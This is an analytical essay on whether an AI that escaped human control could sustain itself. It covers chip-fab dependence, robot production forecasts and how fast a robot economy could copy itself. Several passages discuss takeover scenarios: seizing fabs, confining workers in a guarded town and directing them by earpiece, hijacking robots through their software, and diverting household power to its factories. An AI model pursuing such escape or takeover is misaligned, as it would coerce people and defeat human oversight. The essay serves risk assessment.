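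New fabs also take years to build. SemiWiki quotes C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, as saying that construction takes two to three years and reaching full output another one to two, with "no shortcuts". Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* recounts that Wei was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan for a giant fab. He has an interest in discouraging rivals, but TSMC's own record is similar. It started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and, according to Focus Taiwan, began commercial production there in the last quarter of 2024.

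An AI that took over existing fabs would not have to build its own, but it would have to keep every machine in them running, along with the suppliers of everything those machines consume.

### If every chip worker vanished

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity could well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan, he said, know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

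Small gaps in this tacit knowledge matter because errors compound. Suppose a chip needs 500 steps and a fault in any one of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 61% of the chips will work, but if that rate falls to 99%, fewer than 1% will.

Cotra replied that AI companies and chip makers would probably have trained AIs on these jobs already, because automating the work is profitable. She added that AIs might also become so good at learning that they wouldn't need such training. They would read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

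TSMC is already writing down a lot of what its workers know. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, about 50,000 a year. The company is also turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software procedures, and it combines generative AI with its experts' knowledge to trace faults. Once somebody has recorded a technique, an AI that works for TSMC or steals its files can learn it.

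It is harder to tell how much knowledge remains unrecorded. TSMC plans its training on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and 10% from courses. This split is a common management rule of thumb, not a measurement, but a company that could teach the work from documents would have little reason to adopt it.

Trial and error would be slow in a fab. If each experiment had to wait six months for finished chips, ten experiments in a row would take five years. Fabs avoid some of this wait by measuring wafers partway through, and ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection machine can bring findings forward by up to a month and a half. An AI could also try different settings on many wafers at once. Ten rounds would therefore probably take less than five years, but thinking faster wouldn't shorten the time needed to process each wafer.

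Unlike Lee's survivors, an AI could give every copy of itself whatever one copy had learned, which would be a large advantage. TSMC can't copy its engineers, and according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide*, the company has already mobilised almost every team in Taiwan that it can spare. An AI could use what it learned at its first fab to run later ones, so the first would be much harder to run than the hundredth.

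ASML has dealt with a small version of Lee's problem. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 lithography machines, which it introduced in the early 1990s, are still in use, but the engineers who understood them are retiring and suppliers are dropping old parts. About ten years ago the company started a programme to keep them running until at least 2035. Its engineers track down lost documents, work out how old components function and redesign the electronics. So people can recover forgotten knowledge from a machine, at least if they already understand lithography and the machine is far simpler than an EUV one.

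### Rebuilding the knowledge in Arizona and China

When TSMC built its fab in Arizona, it had its own procedures, its usual suppliers and the same kinds of machine it ran in Taiwan. It still announced a delay in 2023, which it blamed on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The fab now makes chips, but the know-how was transferred largely through people who already had it.

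China's attempt to copy ASML's machines is closer to what Lee had in mind. A Chinese team completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters reporting summarised by TrendForce (2025). The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources think 2030 is more realistic. The prototype can generate EUV light but had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

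The builders of China's reported EUV system used parts from ASML's older machines. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* cites a source who believes the project would have been impossible without former ASML engineers. Huawei, which has a central role in the project, has tried to recruit such engineers since at least 2020. Asia Times describes a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. If the 2030 date is right, copying EUV will have taken about a decade, even with expert help.

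Yet outsiders have tended to overestimate how long China would need. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2025 that it would take China "many, many years" to get this far, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Reuters reported that the prototype was finished early that year.

Something similar happened with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that China would make them on a commercial scale around the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month later, Potkin reported for Reuters in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that a state-owned company in Shanghai had started making them.

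The company reportedly plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James puts ASML's output at 130 a year, so five machines hardly refute a forecast about commercial scale. Potkin's source also says the company's machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. But Chinese suppliers are increasingly providing the parts too. *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that SMEE, a Shanghai toolmaker, says it gets over 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing machines from Chinese suppliers.

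Lee's survivors would have complete, working ASML machines, unlike China's engineers, but they would lack the people China had who had built or run one. The Chinese record makes a decade or so seem more likely than several decades, but it covers only one kind of machine, and the survivors would have to restart the rest of the supply chain at the same time. An AI that had trained inside the industry would start from a much better position than the survivors.

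### How many people AI needs

TSMC and ASML together employ about 135,000 people. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, nearly all of whom would have to work elsewhere.

Lee listed many jobs that depend on people, such as mining ores, cutting timber, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. Cotra asked whether millions of robots plus a few thousand people might be enough. Lee didn't think so, because robots still couldn't do the last 1% of many of these scattered jobs.

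The number of people an AI needs depends partly on how widely the remaining work is spread. To use invented figures, suppose AI needs 20 million workers today and robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining 1% would keep only 200,000 people busy. But if that work comes up at 500,000 sites, and each site needs somebody on hand, the AI would need 500,000 people, most of whom would have little to do. Travelling repair crews would reduce that number wherever a breakdown could wait a few days.

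Nobody has properly counted how many workers an AI would need, and the answer depends on which jobs are included. A forum post, *Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?*, puts the world's energy workforce at about 67 million people in 2022. Data centres use roughly 2% of the world's electricity, and 2% of that workforce is about 1.3 million people. But a grid, a gas field or a port can't run with 2% of its staff, so the number of people needed is much larger than AI's share of the output suggests.

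Essential workers also need other people to grow their food and treat their illnesses. If each one depends on two others, replacing a million essential workers with robots reduces the number of people needed by three million, minus those who maintain the robots. The number of people needed could therefore fall faster than the number of automated jobs rises.

An AI could control a workforce of thousands far more easily than one of millions, since it could house them all in one guarded town. Its control would also depend on how hard the workers were to replace. A thousand irreplaceable lithography engineers could bargain with the AI or cripple it by walking out, but a thousand people who worked by following its instructions could not, because it could instruct other people through earpieces instead.

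### Yamakawa's list of technologies

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, has tried to work out everything an AI would need to survive without people. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies in five groups: maintaining and copying hardware, managing energy and materials, sensing, learning, and communicating and cooperating. Chip making falls mostly in the hardware group, which includes running semiconductor factories, supplying spare parts and self-replicating.

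He then asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly over a century). They rated each technology for four situations: people help on the spot, people help from a distance, AIs work alone on Earth, and AIs work alone in space.

In four of the five runs, the ratings were higher when there was less human help. For AIs alone on Earth, two of those runs gave a century or more for many of the technologies, and the other two gave several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics. Yamakawa concludes that an AI without human support would probably need more than 100 years at the current level of technology, mainly because of the hardware. Even with full support, it might need several decades.

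The fifth run gave the opposite result. Gemini rated most of the technologies as easiest for AIs alone in space, where they might take only a few decades, although an earlier Gemini run had agreed with ChatGPT. Yamakawa warns against putting much trust in the predictions, and they deserve very little, since repeating the question can reverse the answer. The chatbots were also from 2024 or earlier, and three of the 21 items concern ethics, including judging by human moral standards, which an AI could survive without.

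Yamakawa's list is more useful than his dates because it separates abilities that an AI could improve on a computer, such as learning, from those that require physical experiments, such as making and replacing hardware. He expects AI to speed up research on the first kind much more than on the second. He also says that people might deliberately hold back the hardware technologies to keep their bargaining power, and that an AI determined to survive might resist.

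### Putting off the need for new chips

An AI might not need to make new chips for years. If it lost 9% of its chips a year, the rate from Meta's training run, it could keep the same number of copies running by making its software about 10% more efficient each year (1 / 0.91 ≈ 1.10). Developers have recently improved efficiency much faster than that. Cotra expects such gains to run out eventually, but a tenfold total gain would make up for about 24 years of losses at that rate. This assumes that the pumps, power units and other equipment would last as long or that the AI could replace them.

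When the AI did need new chips, it could start with simpler ones. Immersion DUV machines can print features of the 28-nanometre class in a single exposure, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, and fabs can reach 7 nanometres with them by exposing the same layer several times. TSMC made NVIDIA's A100 with a 7-nanometre process that used no EUV machines. It would take about seven A100s to match one of NVIDIA's newer B200s at the arithmetic that AI models rely on, and they would draw up to 2,800 watts, against 1,200 for the B200. The extra electricity would be a heavy cost for a company that competes on price, but an AI with electricity to spare could accept it.

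Even older technology would produce slower chips still. Google made its first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, with 28-nanometre technology, and a B200 does about 50 times as many comparable calculations a second. But machines for making older chips are plentiful and last a long time. ASML says about 95% of the lithography systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

An AI that made simpler chips wouldn't need EUV machines, but it would still need most of the rest of the supply chain. A 28-nanometre fab needs pure wafers, light-sensitive coatings, special gases, and people or robots to clean its etching chambers. The AI would also need memory, and if it couldn't make the high-bandwidth kind, its processors would be idle much of the time until data arrived.

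## How soon enough capable robots could be built

An AI that wanted to do without people would need robots, probably millions of them, that could do manual work such as changing a pump or cleaning an etching chamber. Someone might build a robot as good as a technician years before factories could make enough of them, or factories might make millions of robots that still couldn't do this work.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

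Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's *humanoids*, robots with arms and a roughly human shape, do so little useful work. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, in which case better software could make existing robots useful almost immediately. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades and a cut finger heals by itself.

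The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, goes further than Lee. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people's manual skill within decades, mainly because that skill depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 nerve endings that sense pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes a woman who took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, but needed four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips.

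Robot companies train their machines largely on video, which doesn't record touch. Brooks argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech and images because engineers already knew how to record, store and replay them, which nobody can yet do for touch. He adds that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. The usual robot hand is still a two-fingered gripper, a type that dates from the mid-1960s.

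In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) replies that simple hands are enough if the mind controlling them is good. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. A hook has no sense of touch, though its user can feel the pull of the cable. Binder also points out that a robot needn't grip a tool made for human fingers if the tool is mounted directly on its arm.

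Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. Brooks expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, but with wheels, grippers and suction cups, and in different forms for different jobs. The robots' form wouldn't matter to an escaped AI, provided that some mix of machines could do every job it needed.

One of Brooks's objections would hardly matter to an escaped AI. He says that full-size walking robots are dangerous when they fall, because doubling a robot's height means using about eight times the energy to keep it upright, and he advises people to stay three metres away. This is a good reason to keep such robots out of workplaces shared with people, but it doesn't apply to a factory with no people in it.

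### What robots could do by late 2026

To show how far robots had to go, Brooks cited his colleague Benjie Holson's list of everyday challenges, which included using a key and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he published the list in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

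Three months later, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had done many of the tasks. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots with cameras and simple grippers that unlocked a door, washed a greasy pan, made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a sock inside out. Holson had expected some of these to need force feedback or many-fingered hands. According to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admitted that he "was wrong on all those counts".

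The robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average, and the company had to collect data for each task, though usually less than nine hours' worth. Their hardware limited them in two cases. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool.

In February, Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated robots on a wider range of jobs. The table gives some of its findings.

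| Job | Best evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed | In commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | A humanoid worked for an hour with a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a person | Works in the lab |
| Folding basic laundry | One company's robot folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers in three months, but varied clothes are harder | Works in the lab |
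| Connecting cables inside a PC | Robots can plug in connectors they can easily reach; none had tried the whole job in a cramped case | Serious limits, even in the lab |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | A robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing | Early research |

Repairing a server or a chip-making machine is more like the last two jobs than the first two. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3–10 times slower than people, but they thought it a bigger problem that robots had rarely been shown to cope with new objects and places. For example, a robot that had learned to open one lock might fail to open another.

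General-purpose AI models have since made rapid progress at controlling robots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and an employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the fifth attempt "astonishingly good". The model had no special training for this, but it was slow and clumsy. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that the model put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 tries but placed a round puzzle piece in only 2. It took more than 18 seconds to decide on each step and once spent four hours and $55 putting a pen in a holder.

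The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on 16 jobs with a real two-armed robot, repeating each job 30 times. ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later. The newer model tied a knot, which no AI had done before in this test, and spread out a T-shirt, a task earlier models had failed 143 times.

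A new model doubled the score on the same test, which is good evidence for Cotra's view that brains were the bigger problem. The result doesn't answer everything Brooks says about touch. In a reply to a reader, he describes finding the right object by feel in a bag he can't see into. A technician does much the same when reaching for a cable behind a pump. Robots that succeed 41% of the time also can't keep a fab running.

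We can learn even less about repair from these tests. Folding a shirt 30 times doesn't show whether a robot's elbow will last a year. The Chinese company AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a working prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are "entirely separate challenges". Battery life seems easier to deal with. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, but a robot that stays at one workstation can use a power cable.

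The slower the robots are, the more of them an AI would need. A robot that works 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in 6.7 hours if it is three times slower than the person, and in two hours if it is ten times slower. At those speeds, replacing a million people who work eight-hour days would take between 1.2 million and 4 million robots.

### How many robots factories make now

Epoch AI also published the most detailed study of how fast those numbers could grow, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). It estimated output in 2025 and its doubling time.

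| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid robot output kept doubling every six months, factories would be making about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and because most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than for work. They think the slower trend for four-legged robots, which customers buy for inspection and security, is more reliable.

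Output has continued to grow almost as fast in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint also counted 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the last quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the total for 2025, or a doubling every seven months.

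Other counts differ a lot. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives one firm's estimate of 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the same months. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) notes that Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, left out models on wheels when it announced that it had made about 18,000.

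Few humanoid robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that 13% of humanoids went to manufacturing in the first half of the year, and 5% went to warehouses and logistics. On Counterpoint's figures, an AI that escaped today could find perhaps 60,000 humanoids worldwide, many of them performing on stage or helping researchers collect data. Two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three quarters of those shipped in early 2026, so governments looking for suspicious bulk orders could check those companies first.

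### What happened in wartime

Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Almost every employer would want some. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, at the speed of a person paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of that speed, it would take about six months.

Economists call such a jump in demand a *demand shock*, and the closest precedents come from wars. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after the shock. The last column converts the growth rate after the shock into a doubling time.

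| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |
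| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. For fighter planes, the multiplier is 2.8 / 1.25, or about 2.2. The range leaves out rubber, which sped up far more, and drones, which sped up less. With only six cases, which vary widely, the range is a rough guide at best.

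They apply it to a shock at the end of 2027, when they assume humanoid robot output will be about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. Three years of wartime-style growth would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks. An escaped AI couldn't give such orders unless it already controlled a government, but companies might switch to making robots without being ordered to, because robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to private buyers than tanks were.

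### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also estimated growth from what it would require, which gives lower numbers. One requirement is new factories to build the robots. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6–9 months is possible in China if money is not a constraint, though 10–12 is normal. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an old car plant takes 6–10 months.

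Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The car industry could manage this, since it already makes tens of millions of vehicles a year.

Parts are a tighter limit. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year and tens of billions of bearings, so robots could use those without anyone noticing. The scarce part is the precision *reducer*, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. The reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 reducers.

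Two kinds of gear reducer limit how many humanoid robots can be built. Suppliers make about 3 million precision planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A typical humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so there are enough of each for 500,000 robots a year, assuming all of them go into humanoids. At the growth rate of 2026, humanoid makers would reach that limit some time in 2028.

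The number of robots that can be built also depends on how complex their hands are. Epoch AI's figures assume fairly simple hands. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if most robots were like that, each might need three times as many reducers. If Binder is right that grippers will do, the same supply of reducers would be enough for far more robots.

Suppliers of reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, can expand because their factories need accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but not the clean rooms and nanometre precision of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and they think a sudden surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

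### Three years after a demand shock

Given the limits on both factories and gears, Denain and Rivière judge that factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5–10 million a year plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Factories would spend much of 2028 getting ready, leaving only about two years for rapid growth. For four-legged robots, their central estimate is 8–15 million a year.

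Forecasts that don't assume a sudden leap in ability are much lower. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects just over 510,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2030. Another firm, Omdia, thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026).

Even on the optimistic figures, an AI that relied on humanoids would probably still be short of workers in 2031. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would make about 7.5 million humanoids in total over those three years. At the speeds Rivière and Denain measured, these could replace roughly 2 to 6 million people, far fewer than the tens of millions in Cotra's guess. Faster robots, four-legged robots and fixed arms would all help.

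After that, repair, which Lee worries about, could matter more than the number of factories. Output of 10 million robots a year would eventually sustain 50 million robots if each lasted five years, but at most 10 million if each lasted one year.

### How an escaped AI would differ

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. An AI in hiding would need the same people but have to keep its secret from them, so it would probably expand more slowly. It could avoid most of this problem if human companies were already building robots for their own reasons and it only had to influence or hack them.

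The study also assumes that customers want every robot produced and that money doesn't limit production. An escaped AI would have limited money and couldn't place huge orders unnoticed, so the study's figures are also too fast for an AI building a secret workforce. But demand from other buyers would help the AI, because it would put millions of robots in ordinary workplaces, where the AI might take them over through their software.

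The study leaves out planning by a superintelligence, which could only shorten the timeline. Such an AI might design robots with fewer precision gears, get more from existing factories or spot shortages before they stopped a production line. It would still have to wait for builders to put up factories and gear makers to install new machines. If it cut the time to build a Chinese factory from eight months to four, the first wave of robots would arrive four months sooner. Savings of that size could add up to a year or more over several waves.

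The study also leaves out robots that build other robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to speed up production, but only after the first few waves, because a few thousand robots can't add much to a workforce of 100,000. Binder includes them and expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

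## How fast an industry run by robots could copy itself

Building a second car factory today makes sense only if there are workers to run it. People take about twenty years to raise and train, so investors can't quickly increase the supply of workers. If robots could do all the work in factories, including those that make robots, industry could manufacture its own workers. It could then grow as fast as it could copy its own equipment.

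Epoch AI's estimates of robot production leave this effect out, but it could greatly change how long an AI has to wait for enough robots. An AI that has 100,000 robots and needs 10 million might wait nearly seven years if its industry doubles every year, or less than seven weeks if it doubles every week.

### An economy with two industries

A simple example is an economy that makes only steel and machines. In a year, one machine can either make 10 tonnes of steel or build two new machines, each containing 5 tonnes of steel. With 100 machines, growth is fastest when 50 make steel and 50 build machines. The first 50 make 500 tonnes of steel, which the other 50 turn into 100 new machines, so the stock doubles in a year. If 80 machines made steel, the other 20 would build only 40 machines, and 600 tonnes of steel would be left over.

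Suppose somebody then finds a way to build machines ten times faster. The best plan is now to put about 91 machines on steel and 9 on building, and the stock grows by about 180% a year instead of 100%. The tenfold improvement in one industry less than doubles the growth rate, because the slowest input that the economy can't do without limits growth. Even if building took no time, growth couldn't exceed 200% a year, since each machine makes only enough steel for two others in a year.

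The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth rate for an economy with any number of industries, if it reinvests everything it makes. In symbols, the rate is the largest *g* for which

*x* − *Ax* − *Dx* = *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, and *Dx* is what replaces worn-out equipment. The rest adds to the stock of equipment and buildings, *Bx*, which grows at rate *g*.

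Delays lower this rate. If every new machine in the two-industry economy took an extra year to install, the stock of machines would grow by 62% a year instead of 100%. The same delay cuts a faster growth rate by a larger fraction. If each machine could support building ten others a year, the stock would grow by 1,000% a year without the delay but only 270% with it.

### Binder's calculation for 402 industries

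The figures for a real economy come from *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could rearm.

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the 2017 US tables for 402 industries. He assumed that robots and AI could do every job and that nothing else about production changed. Physical output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months.

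His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories on today's schedules | Factories running day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
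| Mines and fuel that need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming roughly half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots make up 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing version of this economy, and data centres make up 0.5%. Construction makes up a fifth, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with about 1% today. The economy can't double in the six weeks that Binder calculates a robot takes to earn back its price, because most of what it has to copy is buildings, machine tools and metalworks.

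Binder's technical tables suggest that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth significantly, although he writes in his article that it wouldn't. On today's schedules, the doubling time would lengthen from 1.2 years to 2.1, which is still extremely fast compared with any real economy.

The result isn't specific to the United States. Binder ran a simpler version of the calculation, assuming free labour, for 18 rich countries. The doubling times ranged from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts.

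### The slow start from today's economy

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of shops, hospitals and houses, but few of the machine tools it would need to make more machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled how it could shift to that mix, with an imaginary planner choosing the best investments and nobody's living standards falling.

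Machinery and metal production would double within months, because both are now tiny compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity generation would grow much more slowly, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment for each unit of electricity they produce. Binder's main estimate is that generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The economy's overall output would also take several years to double, though factories would make tens of millions of robots in that time.

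Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, even if the planner could reuse every part without waste. The United States has about $50 trillion worth, but most of it is either in use or, like houses, no good for making machines.

Binder's planner makes none of the mistakes that real investors and governments would make. But it also has to keep everyone supplied with electricity and consumer goods, which a hostile AI that had taken over a country would not have to do. Such an AI could cut off households and send their power to its factories long before anyone had built a new power station.

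### Speeding up the slowest input

Today's production methods suit a world in which workers are expensive and machines last for decades. Neither condition might apply in a robot economy. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that such an economy could double every four to eight months using only methods that companies use now or have used before.

Some of the gain comes from getting rid of offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. More comes from cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years will be a negligible part of the total for most of its life, so there is little point in making it last. Old methods also help. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, which is an advantage if robots are cheap. The growth rate that Binder calculates for the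 US economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with equipment.

An engineer who commented on the third part suggested making everything smaller. A cutting tool one fifth the size has less distance to travel, so many processes would run about five times faster. He calculated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks and later build full-sized equipment. He admitted that ovens and electric motors don't speed up when they shrink. If his shop needed either, they would limit how fast it could copy itself, as steel does in the two-industry economy.

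Energy is the first input to limit growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates each industry's *payback time*, the time its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. For power from today's solar panels, this is about 1.6 years. An economy that ran on them couldn't double in less than 13 months even if everything else took no resources to produce. Binder puts the doubling time for the whole economy at about 17 months.

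Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed a much lighter solar grid that would need to last only one year. In about ten days, it would generate as much energy as it took to make, and the grid and the factories that make its parts could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. His calculation also covers only energy, so it doesn't show that a whole economy could double in weeks. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow growth much, but robots, vehicles and chips might, because their supply chains are longer and more complicated.

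### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from the research group Forethought, describes a different way the copying time could fall from years to weeks. It divides the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally nanotechnology lets very small machines take over.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour, which needs no new robots, with the AI also planning the work of whole factories. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

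| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers get closer to the best ones | About 2× |
| Average firms get closer to the best-run ones | About 3× |
| Office workers who have lost their jobs move to manual work | About 2× |
| All three together | About 10× |

*The Industrial Explosion*, a forum summary of the argument, says this could happen within a few years. Tenfold seems too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the first two gains probably counts some of the same improvement twice. Binder also expects a much smaller gain from improving firms. In the data he uses, a factory near the top of its industry gets about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad factories. Ten times the output would also need far more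 electricity and steel, however skilled the workers were. If electricity supply takes four years to double, that would slow this stage too.

A smaller gain would still help an escaped AI, since doubling the output of existing factories would give it more robots without any new buildings. But this stage would not make the AI less dependent on people, and Forethought expects more people to do manual work during it than do today.

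Forethought makes two estimates of how fast the number of robots could double once they no longer needed human workers. One is based on US manufacturing, whose yearly output, minus what it buys from other industries, is worth about half as much as its equipment and buildings. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought shortens to a year or less because AIs would run the factories better.

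The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night. It does as much work as six average workers who each earn $40,000 a year, so it earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Forethought then adds the cost of building new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Allowing for cheaper engineering and management lowers it to about one year.

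The main text concludes that the first doublings would take "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". Past growth gives some support to the longer figure. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

*AI 2027* also estimates that a robot economy would take about a year to copy itself if it had to make everything it needed, and less if it could buy from human companies. One of its reference points is that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison favors a short estimate, because the factory buys its steel, glass and electricity from other industries, which a self-sufficient economy would also have to copy.

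The three estimates of about a year are weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because they come from people who read and advise one another. Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its first method, and *AI 2027* says it basically agrees with a Forethought report and refers readers to it. Binder's calculation is the most convincing of the three because it counts suppliers and their suppliers.

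### Why the doublings might get shorter

Forethought expects robots to become cheaper to make as factories make more of them, as many other products have. If a robot costs half as much to build, the same factories can build twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Records from other industries suggest that the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings, typically three.

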